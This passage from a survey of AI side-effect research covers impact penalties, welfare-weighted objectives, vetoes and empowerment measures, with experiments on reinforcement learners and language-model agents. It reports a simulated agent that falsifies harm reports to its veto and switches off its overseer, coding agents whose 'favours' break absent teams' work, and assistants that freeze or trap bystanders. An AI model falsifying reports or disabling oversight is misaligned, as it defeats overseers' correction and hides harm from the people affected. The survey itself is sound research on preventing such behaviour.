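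A short proof shows that this removes all interference in a deterministic world. The larger of the learner's and the copy's step counts is never less than the copy's, so the learner can never earn more from a future task than it would by doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore an optimal policy when there is no task reward.

The proof does not hold when events are random. Suppose that someone walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The learner should let this happen, but should not break the vase on the other nine occasions. To do both, it has to compare its behaviour with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. This can be done in a simulator by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

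In the sushi world, learners without the idle copy interfered in every episode, while learners with it never did. Neither group caused side effects in the other test worlds where the exact method could run. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimates the values instead was less reliable. It cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode, and in the large puzzle it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for a learner with no penalty.

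In a world without chance, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it also fails in the case of the key. The future tasks are only those the learner might have to do, so they don't include Ruth's plans.

### The size of the weight

Whatever the measure, the weight has to be large enough to deter harm and small enough to leave the task worth doing. Suppose the task is worth $R$ and unavoidably causes a deviation $d_n$, and that a harmful short cut adds $g$ to the reward and $d_h$ to the deviation. The learner does the task without the short cut only if

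$$\frac{g}{d_h}<\beta<\frac{R}{d_n}.$$

If $R$ is 1 and $d_n$ is 0.2, the weight has to be below 5. Deterring a short cut that gains 0.1 by frightening the cat, but adds only 0.01 to the deviation, requires a weight above 10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the designer has to find a measure that assigns a larger deviation to frightening the cat.

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences, which a designer facing a new problem would not have. Their later paper uses the largest weight at which the learner still completes its task. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest lowering the weight until the learner does something useful. In their grids, reaching the goal ends the episode and removes every other option, so the full weight $\lambda$ is subtracted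 from the reward. A goal worth 1 is then worth only $1-\lambda$, and a learner with a weight above 1 never finishes.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system is running. They criticise attainable utility preservation because it requires a solved Q-function for each auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to set the weight, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. In their version, any program that can score an action may replace a Q-function. They call these programs *overseers*. With a cautious default action $a_0$, the system picks the action that maximises

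$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $U$ is the main agent's own score and $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. After each step, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. If both are 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a step with no violation lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady when one step in ten is a full violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most $\alpha$, whatever situations the system meets. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, that the overseers score every other action differently from it, and that the system observes its losses.

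One test of the penalty used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels choices for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the player committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent without the penalty and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell to 39.5, close to the 35 earned by the most cautious choices.

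This version can protect people whose losses don't affect the agent, because an overseer for harm may detect those losses. But this reintroduces the judgement about others that an impact penalty was meant to avoid. In the games, a language model also had to count the violations at every step. The absolute value is a problem here too, because it penalises an action for differing from the default even when the harm overseer rates it as kinder.

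The target also permits some violations. After a long period without any, the penalty's weight keeps falling until violations return or the weight reaches zero. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring those separately.

### A penalty for harming absent teams

Language models can also respond to a description of a penalty without any training on it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested this in *The Helpful Agent Problem* with pairs of agents working as software engineers on shared code. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to send requests for changes to other files to a reviewer. One agent, the requester, needed a change in a file that belonged to the other, the owner. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. Each agent earned 10 points for each passing test of its own work and gained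 nothing by helping the other.

Owners often made the change anyway, which the paper calls a *favour*. Other teams, who weren't present, relied on the same files. On "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke something for an absent team, although a more careful change would have satisfied the requester without harming anyone. With three of the four language models tested, 25 to 75 per cent of favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team, compared with at most 1.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

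The researchers then tried to reduce the harm, using only GPT-6 Luna and only trap tasks. In the penalty condition, both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed for an absent team. In two other conditions, the score stayed the same but the agents received a report after each task. Raw feedback listed the failed tests, the shared files that had changed and who had changed them. Causal feedback also identified the exact edit that had caused each failure, which a program found by undoing edits one at a time. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts out of 200 tasks:

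| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but owners also helped less often, and the requesters' success rate fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Causal feedback prevented almost as much harm and raised the requesters' success rate to 83.5 per cent.

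In matched examples, the penalty led to a narrower change in one task and blocked a safe change in another. In the first task, the obvious change was to raise a page limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service. Under the penalty, the requester proposed a separate setting for its own service, and the owner added it. In the second task, an owner without the penalty safely changed how long one service kept its logs. Under the penalty, the owner said it had no objection to the same change but left it to the absent reviewer, so nobody made it.

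The comparison between penalty and feedback is confounded. Agents in the penalty condition also received a running record of points lost and the number of failed tests, so some of the improvement may have come from this information. The feedback reports came with an instruction to take reported failures into account, including those that affected other teams. Each condition had only 20 runs of ten tasks with one model, so the gap between 34 and 36 harmful favours is weak evidence of a real difference.

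In the feedback condition, harming an absent team did not lower the agents' scores, so an agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to change its behaviour. GPT-6 Luna did change, either because it already gave the other teams some weight or because it followed the instruction. A Q-learner with a welfare weight of zero would neither give the other teams weight nor follow the instruction.

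This penalty, like a fixed penalty for hitting the cat, covers only harms that somebody foresaw. Choudhury and colleagues had to know who the absent teams were and write tests for what those teams needed.

Restricting what agents may do prevented more harm but had worse side effects. When the researchers told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still did favours on 61 per cent of tasks, because they could see the requests in a shared channel, and the share that did harm hardly changed. When the researchers told agents to make only the changes their own task needed, agents stopped doing favours, even harmless ones, and the requesters were stuck. In a smaller comparison where the reviewer stayed available throughout, agents did no favours, and the requesters passed 93 per cent of their tasks.

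## Objectives that include others' welfare

An impact penalty gave the delivery robot no reason to hand over Ruth's key, because the formula had no term for what she lost. A designer can add that term by giving the robot a welfare estimate and a welfare weight above zero. The main difficulty is getting the estimate. Bussmann and colleagues derive it from the learner's own experience by having the learner imagine itself in the other's place. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the learner already has some guesses about what others value, and work out how it could use them.

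### Changing places with a cat

The method of Bussmann and colleagues, *Empathic DQN*, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table. The learner trains two networks. The network $Q$ estimates the reward the learner can expect for itself, and the network $Q_{emp}$ chooses its actions. After each step, the program locates the other agent and constructs a swapped state, in which the two have exchanged positions. It then calculates

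$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad y_{emp}=\beta\,y+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{emp},a'),$$

and adjusts $Q$ towards $y$ and $Q_{emp}$ towards $y_{emp}$. Here $s'$ is the new state and $s'_{emp}$ is the same state with the places swapped. The number $\beta$ is the learner's *selfishness*. At 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at 0 the learner pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward.

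Suppose $y$ is 10 if the robot hits a cat but only 9 if it goes around, because the cat could still collide with the robot later. The robot values being in the cat's place at 0 after a hit and 8 after a detour. With weight $\beta$ on $y$ and $1-\beta$ on the value of the cat's place, hitting the cat scores $10\beta$ and going around scores $9\beta+8(1-\beta)=8+\beta$, so the robot goes around if $\beta$ is below about 0.89.

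Both targets take their future values from the selfish network, so the robot evaluates each action as if it will act selfishly from the next step on and the cat will do whatever the robot would do in the cat's place.

In the test world, the cat wanders at random. When the cat and robot collide, the agent that was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends. If the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the grid.

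The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived better. The cat was the only danger in the room, so a robot that got rid of it was safe for the rest of the episode. Nobody had rewarded the robots for hitting the cat. Less selfish robots learnt more slowly, but eventually learnt to survive without harming the cat.

This robot can learn that collisions are bad for cats only because they are also bad for robots. If the robot were too sturdy for the cat to damage, it would learn nothing about the cat's injuries by changing places with the cat.

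A second test examined sharing between a robot and a human, who again moved at random, with nine batteries to collect. An agent's first battery was worth 1, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less than the last. A robot that took all nine would get 5.4, while a split of five and four would give the two agents 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. The most selfish robots collected the most batteries, and those with a selfishness $\beta$ of 0.25 took fewer than the human did. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gave the most equal division of reward. However, the robot values the human's position by what the robot itself could collect from there, which overestimates what a human moving at random will collect.

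### Adding other agents' returns

In the main setting of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the learner finishes its task and then others, who follow fixed policies, use the same space. The learner has a set of possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. They can belong to different agents or be rival guesses about one agent. Its own reward $r_1$ counts with a caring coefficient $\alpha_1$. When it finishes in state $s'$, it also receives $\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$, where $F$ takes one of three forms:

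- *Average:* $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- *Worst case:* $\min_V V(s')$, over every $V$ with a probability above zero
- *No worsening:* $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\{V(s'),V(s_0)\}$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the learner started

The average version rewards the learner for helping others as well as for not harming them. The no-worsening version deducts reward when others end up worse off than at the start, but does not reward improvements.

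For example, suppose a robot may move a shared key that now hangs 6 metres along a corridor. Three people will need the key, and their doors are at 0, 1 and 10 metres. Each person loses a point for every metre walked. Each version counts the lost points as follows.

| Key hangs at | Average | Worst case | No worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 5 metres | 4.7 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 6 metres | 5.0 | 6 | 5.0 |

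The average version moves the key to 1 metre, near the two neighbours. The worst-case version moves it to the midpoint. The no-worsening version leaves it where it is, because any move would lengthen someone's walk. An experiment with six agents sharing a doll produced the same pattern.

The learner receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it has an incentive never to finish if it expects others to do badly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will still finish if every step gives it a negative reward, it does not discount future rewards, and at least one policy is certain to finish. Under these conditions, never finishing would make its total reward negative infinity.

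Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, compared the average version of the considerate learner with a learner that values future tasks by its own abilities. In one test, cooking contaminates a kitchen with peanut, and the next cook is allergic. The second learner took one step to clean up, which would have been enough for itself, but the next cook could not cook at all. The considerate learner took two steps to disinfect the kitchen. In another test, a tall learner that considered only its own abilities put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook who came next needed an extra step. In both tests, the considerate learner was given the next cook's value function with certainty, so the results show the benefit of having that information but not how a learner could get it.

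### One key between two agents

When several agents work at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the others' expected rewards at every step instead of at the end:

$$r_{sim}=\alpha_1 r_1+\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j.$$

Here $r^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th guess at agent $i$'s reward, and $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that it is right. In a test of this, two agents each had to fetch wood and a hammer, make a box in a factory and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the second agent loses 100 if it never gets the key. The learner settled on one of three behaviours, depending on its coefficient for the second agent.

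| What the learner does | Learner's reward | Other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learner weights its own gains and losses by 1 and the other agent's by $\alpha$. If it returns the key, it loses 1 and the other agent gains 90, so it returns the key only if $\alpha$ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. If it lets the other agent go first, it loses 8 and the other agent gains 8, so it waits only if $\alpha$ is above 1.

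A very small weight therefore prevents nearly all the damage, but on the farm a weight of 0.1 left the cattle with about a tenth of a unit of water. The results differ because the learner has no further use for the key once it has made its box, while the crop can use all the water.

Raising the coefficient above 1 only moves the burden from one agent to the other, and in the version where the agents take turns, a high coefficient also lowered their average reward. The first agent gave up 12 in reward to carry extra wood to the factory for the next one, although the next agent could have fetched it at a loss of no more than 12. A learner with coefficient $\alpha$ gives up reward $c$ to give another agent a gain $g$ whenever $\alpha g>c$, so at a coefficient of 5 it would give up 12 to save another agent 3.

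### Courtesy, sympathy and rescue

In 2018, Sun and colleagues proposed a courtesy term for autonomous cars that applies the same idea. In the earlier merging example, cutting in gains the car 4 and makes the driver lose 5, so a car with this term stays behind if its weight on the driver's loss is above 0.8.

A fixed weight is awkward when the other agent is hostile. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the video game Pac-Man, in which the learner eats pellets and loses 500 points if a ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can temporarily harm the ghost instead, for 50 points. The learner infers the ghost's reward from the ghost's behaviour and combines it with its own:

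$$R_{symp}=\beta R+(1-\beta)\,L\,\hat R_{ghost},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}.$$

The factor $L$ rescales the inferred reward. $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the action would leave the ghost better off than the learner, and $c$ sets how sharply the weight $\beta$ reacts to $\rho$. The formula therefore gives more weight to whichever of the two would do worse. In the smallest maze, $\beta$ averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got the learner killed.

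The sympathetic learner harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect it won more because always keeping away from the ghost is an easier policy to learn. If so, being considerate required unusually little sacrifice in this game. In another test, the learner gave up a point to open a door for an agent that could not otherwise reach its pellets.

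Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combine changing places with the random auxiliary rewards of attainable utility preservation. The learner estimates how much of each random reward it could collect from its own position and from another's. It then loses reward for lowering the first set of values and gains reward for raising the second. The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The learner earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and this task reward does not depend on what happens to vats or people.

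In the four layouts with a trapped person, this learner rescued the person at least 99.5 per cent of the time. With the side-effect penalty but without the term for the other person, it made the rescue at most 0.3 per cent of the time, because the rescue requires smashing a vat, which is irreversible. In the simplest layout without a person, the full method left the vat whole 99 per cent of the time. Empathic DQN mostly rescued people whose vat was close to its route.

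All these experiments use gridworlds or similarly small environments. Each has one other agent or a handful, usually with a fixed policy, and the researchers give the programs the other agents' positions. The experiments show that the formulas can produce considerate behaviour once an estimate of others' welfare is available, but they provide little evidence that a robot could obtain a good estimate in a street or a home.

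### Whose values, and from where

Changing places works only to the extent that the two agents are alike, as in the example of the robot that would plug a cat into the wall. Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only negative rewards, following the rule "do not do to others what you would not want done to you". The robot would then not plug in the cat, but it would still overlook harms that robots don't suffer, such as cold and hunger. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. A cat could do this by yowling, but the robot would have to recognise the signal.

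Random rewards are a better reply because they do not belong to any particular task, so a robot that uses them attaches no special value to wall sockets. But it still projects its own abilities onto others. In the vat experiment, the learner discovered that vats are bad by walking into one and getting stuck for the rest of the episode, so a learner that could climb out would see little wrong with leaving a child inside.

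Senadeera and colleagues object that Empathic DQN assumes the other agent has the learner's goals, and they infer its goals from its behaviour instead. But their method still assumes that the other agent's reward depends on the same features as the learner's, such as pellets eaten and steps taken, and infers only the weights. The learner therefore could not represent a goal that depended on other features.

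The inferred weights are also strange. In the second maze, the learner estimated that being harmed was worth −150 to the ghost and an ordinary step −224, which would make an ordinary step worse for the ghost than being harmed. The ghost's program makes it chase the learner most of the time and otherwise move at random, so its behaviour probably provides little evidence about what would be bad for it. The same difficulty would arise with a sleeping cat or a person who cannot move.

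Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources of others' values, but don't settle on one. They warn that designers who use the wrong values may believe a policy is protecting people when it isn't. Their worst-case version gives some protection against uncertainty because the learner has to do tolerably well on every guess in its set, but it doesn't protect against possibilities left out of the set.

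### Comparing and adding welfare

Knowing exactly what each being prefers would not settle how to add their welfare together. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its choices the same, so its choices don't reveal the size of the unit. But the multiplication can change the behavior of a learner that cares about that agent's rewards. In the key example, it would lower the two thresholds from 1/90 and 1 to 1/900 and 1/10. A learner with a coefficient of 0.5 would then let the other agent go first, instead of returning the key on its way out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

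One answer is the rescaling factor $L$, which makes the absolute values of the other agent's inferred weights add up to the same total as the learner's. This puts the numbers on one scale, but only by assuming that the totals should be equal. Suppose the total is 100. An animal that cares only about not being kicked gets −100 for a kick, while one that cares equally about ten things, including not being kicked, gets −10, although the kick may hurt both the same.

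Many decisions don't need a precise comparison, though precision matters when the stakes on the two sides are close. Here, any coefficient between 1/90 and 1 makes the learner return the key on its way out. A designer who chose 0.1 could be wrong about the unit by a factor of nearly ten in either direction without changing what the learner does.

Adding welfare also permits sacrificing one person for several. Recall the surgeon who could kill a healthy patient to save five dying ones, and count life as 1 and death as 0:

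- The average version favours the killing, by 5/6 to 1/6.
- The worst-case version is indifferent, since somebody dies either way.
- The no-worsening version opposes it. The five were dying at the start, so saving them earns no credit, while the sixth patient's death counts as a loss.

Most people would want the last answer, but the rule that produces it also gives the surgeon no reason to cure the five with a harmless pill. Bussmann and colleagues face a similar choice when they consider extending their method to several other agents. Averaging the estimates would make the learner utilitarian, while taking the minimum would make it focus on whoever is worst off.

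Unequal coefficients can lead a learner to burden one bystander for another's sake. In another experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. The learner gives itself and a third agent a coefficient of 1. It walks through the garden if the gardener's coefficient is 0 and goes around if it is 1. If the gardener's coefficient is 10, the learner loses 50 by building a fence, which saves the gardener 20 but forces the third agent to take the longer path as well.

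A designer could also make a coefficient negative, by mistake or on purpose, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this among the possible misuses of their method. A learner with a coefficient of zero keeps the key because returning it takes an extra step, but it would return the key for a reward of 2. With a coefficient of −0.1, the other agent's loss of 90 is worth 9 to the learner, so it would refuse even a reward of 8. The researchers propose checking a finished policy in simulation before using it. This should catch a mistake, but it would not stop a designer who wants the harm. A more accurate estimate of others' welfare would let a learner with a negative coefficient harm them more precisely.

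### Weights and constraints

A large enough reward can outweigh a positive welfare weight, just as it could outweigh the fixed penalty for hitting the cat. A constraint instead rules out harmful actions first, and the learner then pursues its task with whatever actions remain.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) compares objectives that include others' welfare with objectives that leave it out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people as a mother cares about her child. In the paper, the learner starts as the child, and a "mother" program judges its actions only during training. People in a small simulated world ask for water, which they need within two steps. The child receives a reward of 3, as thanks, for serving someone and $r_o$ for a step of its own task. When the child's objective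 left out what happened to the people, inverting every harm label in the simulated world made no difference to its training.

Suppose that failing to serve a request costs the child $c$. It then prefers its own task once

$$r_o>3+c.$$

A penalty of 10 fails to prevent harm when the task is worth more than 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small factor fails too. With a factor of 0.01, a single reward of about 3,400 is enough to make the system choose the harmful action.

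Balogh therefore uses a veto. A separate network scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the person affected. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It chooses between the permitted actions based on its own reward, and cannot take a forbidden action however high the reward.

The contrast depends on the child's own values having no upper limit. If they always lie between $-M$ and $M$, a penalty above $2M$ works as well as a veto, because even the best forbidden action is then worth less than $M-2M=-M$, the least a permitted action can be worth. A designer who knows $M$ for a learner can therefore make a weight work as a constraint. But it is hard to see how anyone could know $M$ for a capable learner that keeps finding new ways to earn reward.

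A veto has to account for an action's later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child can spend one step on its own task without harming anyone, but it then has no time left to replace the water and serve it. A veto based only on immediate harm allowed 18 avoidable failures in 162 test situations. A veto that also covered later consequences allowed none, and neither did the networks trained to reproduce its decisions. The restriction reduced the child's average return from 68.7 to 22.7. These tests covered six tiny worlds with 171 states in total.

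Constraints depend on information about others, just as weights do. Balogh gave the child another action, which falsified the record of what had happened. When the veto learnt from reports, the child soon falsified them at nearly every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the reported harm was zero. Harm stayed at the unavoidable level when the veto depended on the person's actual state. A veto can also be out of date. When two people could ask for water at once, scores learnt with one person at a time allowed the child to delay until it could serve only one of them.

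The veto scores an action by its effect on the worst-affected person. This avoids trading one person's harm against another's benefit, but it ignores how many people the action harms. If the child must leave somebody thirsty, leaving one person thirsty scores the same as leaving five, and the child's own reward decides between them. A weighted sum would favour leaving only one person thirsty. A designer could combine the two by vetoing serious harms and using welfare weights to choose among the remaining actions.

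Neither the objective nor the veto would protect a being the designer had left out. In a separate simulation, the child could switch off the mother, and nothing in its objective or veto covered harm to her. The child switched her off when the thanks for serving someone were worth less than about 0.82 times its own task.

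## Protecting what others are able to do

Weighting others' welfare in a learner's objective is only as useful as the estimate of that welfare, and often nobody knows what others want or how they feel. The learner can instead protect what they are able to do. For example, if a delivery robot shares a storeroom key with Ruth, an objective based on her options would give the robot a reason to hand over the key, because she can't get into the storeroom without it, whatever she wants to do there.

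The usual measure of options is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a person in state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A)}\big[H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A,s)\big].$$

$A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state that follows it, and $p(A)$ is how often the person would choose each sequence. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals $\log_2 n$ for $n$ equally likely outcomes. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did, so the difference measures how much her actions determine what happens.

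Suppose a person is in a room with one open door and has time to walk through it. She can stay or leave, and her action determines which of the two places she ends up in. If she chooses each half the time, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With three open doors to three different rooms, she can end up in four places, and her empowerment is 2 bits. Du and colleagues point out that opening another door doesn't increase her empowerment if it is too small for her or leads to the same place as an open door.

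Unreliable actions add less to empowerment. If the single door jams half the time, the maximum is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits, which she reaches by trying the door two times in five. If a robot carries her to one of four rooms at random whatever she does, both terms are 2 bits, so her empowerment is zero.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call this maximum *potential* empowerment. *Effective* empowerment is the same difference for one particular way of choosing actions. A sleeping cat that always stays put has an effective empowerment of zero, so shutting it in a cupboard can't lower that number. But its potential empowerment falls, because it could have gone elsewhere.

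### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues trained assistants on the reward $R+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$, where $R$ covers general matters such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient $c$ resembles a caring coefficient, but it weights the person's options instead of their welfare. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. With the empowerment reward, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average.

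An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements did better when it chose between two candidates, one of them right, and it succeeded 100 per cent of the time in 2.6 steps. Success fell to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate, and was 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from a list of two. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block in place.

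Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot program that could override their controls. Empowerment was too slow to compute exactly, so they based the copilot's bonus on the spread of positions the craft could drift to. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this bonus and 17 per cent without it. But when the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

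Measuring empowerment normally requires a simulator to try out the other agent's actions. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed measures that a helper can estimate by watching the other agent. One counts the states that agent can reach within $n$ steps. Another is the entropy of those states, which equals effective empowerment if actions have deterministic results. They justify these measures with a theorem by Turner and others that, for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open. The theorem doesn't guarantee that more options will help with a particular goal.

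In one grid environment, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learnt to stand there, which let the leader walk through to an apple. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's choices were better at keeping it from being caught than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. This may be because that reward gave the helpers feedback only when a pursuer caught the leader.

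This went wrong in another grid, where the apple lay in a dead end that gave the leader few places to go. A helper that considered only the leader's next few steps blocked the entrance, which left the leader with many places to go but no way to reach the apple. A longer horizon prevented this, but the designer had to know that one was needed.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These experiments reward the helper for one agent's options and leave bystanders out. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps:

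$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}_B(S_t;\pi)\Big],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

$\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same place. If $D_B$ is above zero, the trained assistant has caused *bystander disempowerment*.

Their theorem concerns *local trade-off actions*. Compared with the reference, such an action raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes than the reference assistant would, with later ones discounted, and let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander could gain from all the other differences between them. The bystander is disempowered if

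$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon.$$

If each of ten extra trade-off actions takes at least 0.3 bits from the bystander, the total loss is at least 3 bits, which other gains of up to 2 bits could not offset. Yang and colleagues show that blocking a narrow passage is one such action, if it lets the user do more and leaves the bystander fewer places to go. The proof is only a sum of losses minus gains. It doesn't predict when training will produce an assistant that blocks passages, so the experiments matter more.

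Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5×5 grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, after which a new goal appears elsewhere, and both follow a fixed path-planning program. The user starts boxed in, so the assistant has something to do. One kind of assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The table shows the percentage of 100 random layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

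| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The most capable assistant produced both the lowest and the highest figures. The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. Greater capability did not always increase harm. An empowerment-maximising assistant that could move any box did less harm than one that had to stand next to it, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the first had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

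The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and then stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left it there. The goal-inferring assistant with the power to freeze used that power whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

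Yang and colleagues think the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's options already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, this simplification protected the bystander, and a more accurate model might restore the incentive to freeze it.

The paper counts any fall in empowerment, however slight, so an assistant that raises the bystander's empowerment as often as it lowers it would also produce a rate near 50 per cent. The figure of 96 per cent is much harder to explain that way. The reference assistant acts at random and sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner can count as harmful. Compared with having no assistant at all, it would only have failed to help. The results show that the assistant's objective can matter a great deal to a bystander,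 but they do not show how often assistants in homes or offices disempower anyone.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts that involved keys and in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell. The method also requires the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what actions each can take.

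### Counting everyone's power

A plain sum treats a person's tenth bit of choice like their first. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that gives priority to people with little power. They first measure each person's power by the goals that person could attain:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta}.$$

$C_{h,g}$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$ if they had it, discounted for delay. The goals include any the person might have, so the robot never has to guess which one they do have. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, which gives more weight to reliable outcomes. With $\zeta=2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results between them is worth $\log_2(4\times 0.25)=0$ bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

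The second step combines everyone's power:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Suppose $\xi$ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so $P$ is 0. If a robot took away one person's last choice and raised the other to 10 bits, the sum of their bits would rise from 2 to 10, but $P$ would fall to about −0.001. No gain for the second person could make up for the first person's loss.

This protection weakens as more people gain. One person's last binary choice is protected against the gains of $k$ others, who also start with 1 bit each, only if $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. When $\xi$ is 1, large gains for two others outweigh the loss of that choice. Protecting it against the gains of a million people would require $\xi$ to be about 20, and $P$ would then depend almost entirely on the power of whoever has the least.

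*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reports a small test of an earlier version of the objective, with a robot and one simulated person in a grid with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person in the grid, the test doesn't show how well the formula shares power between people.

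### What a count of options leaves out

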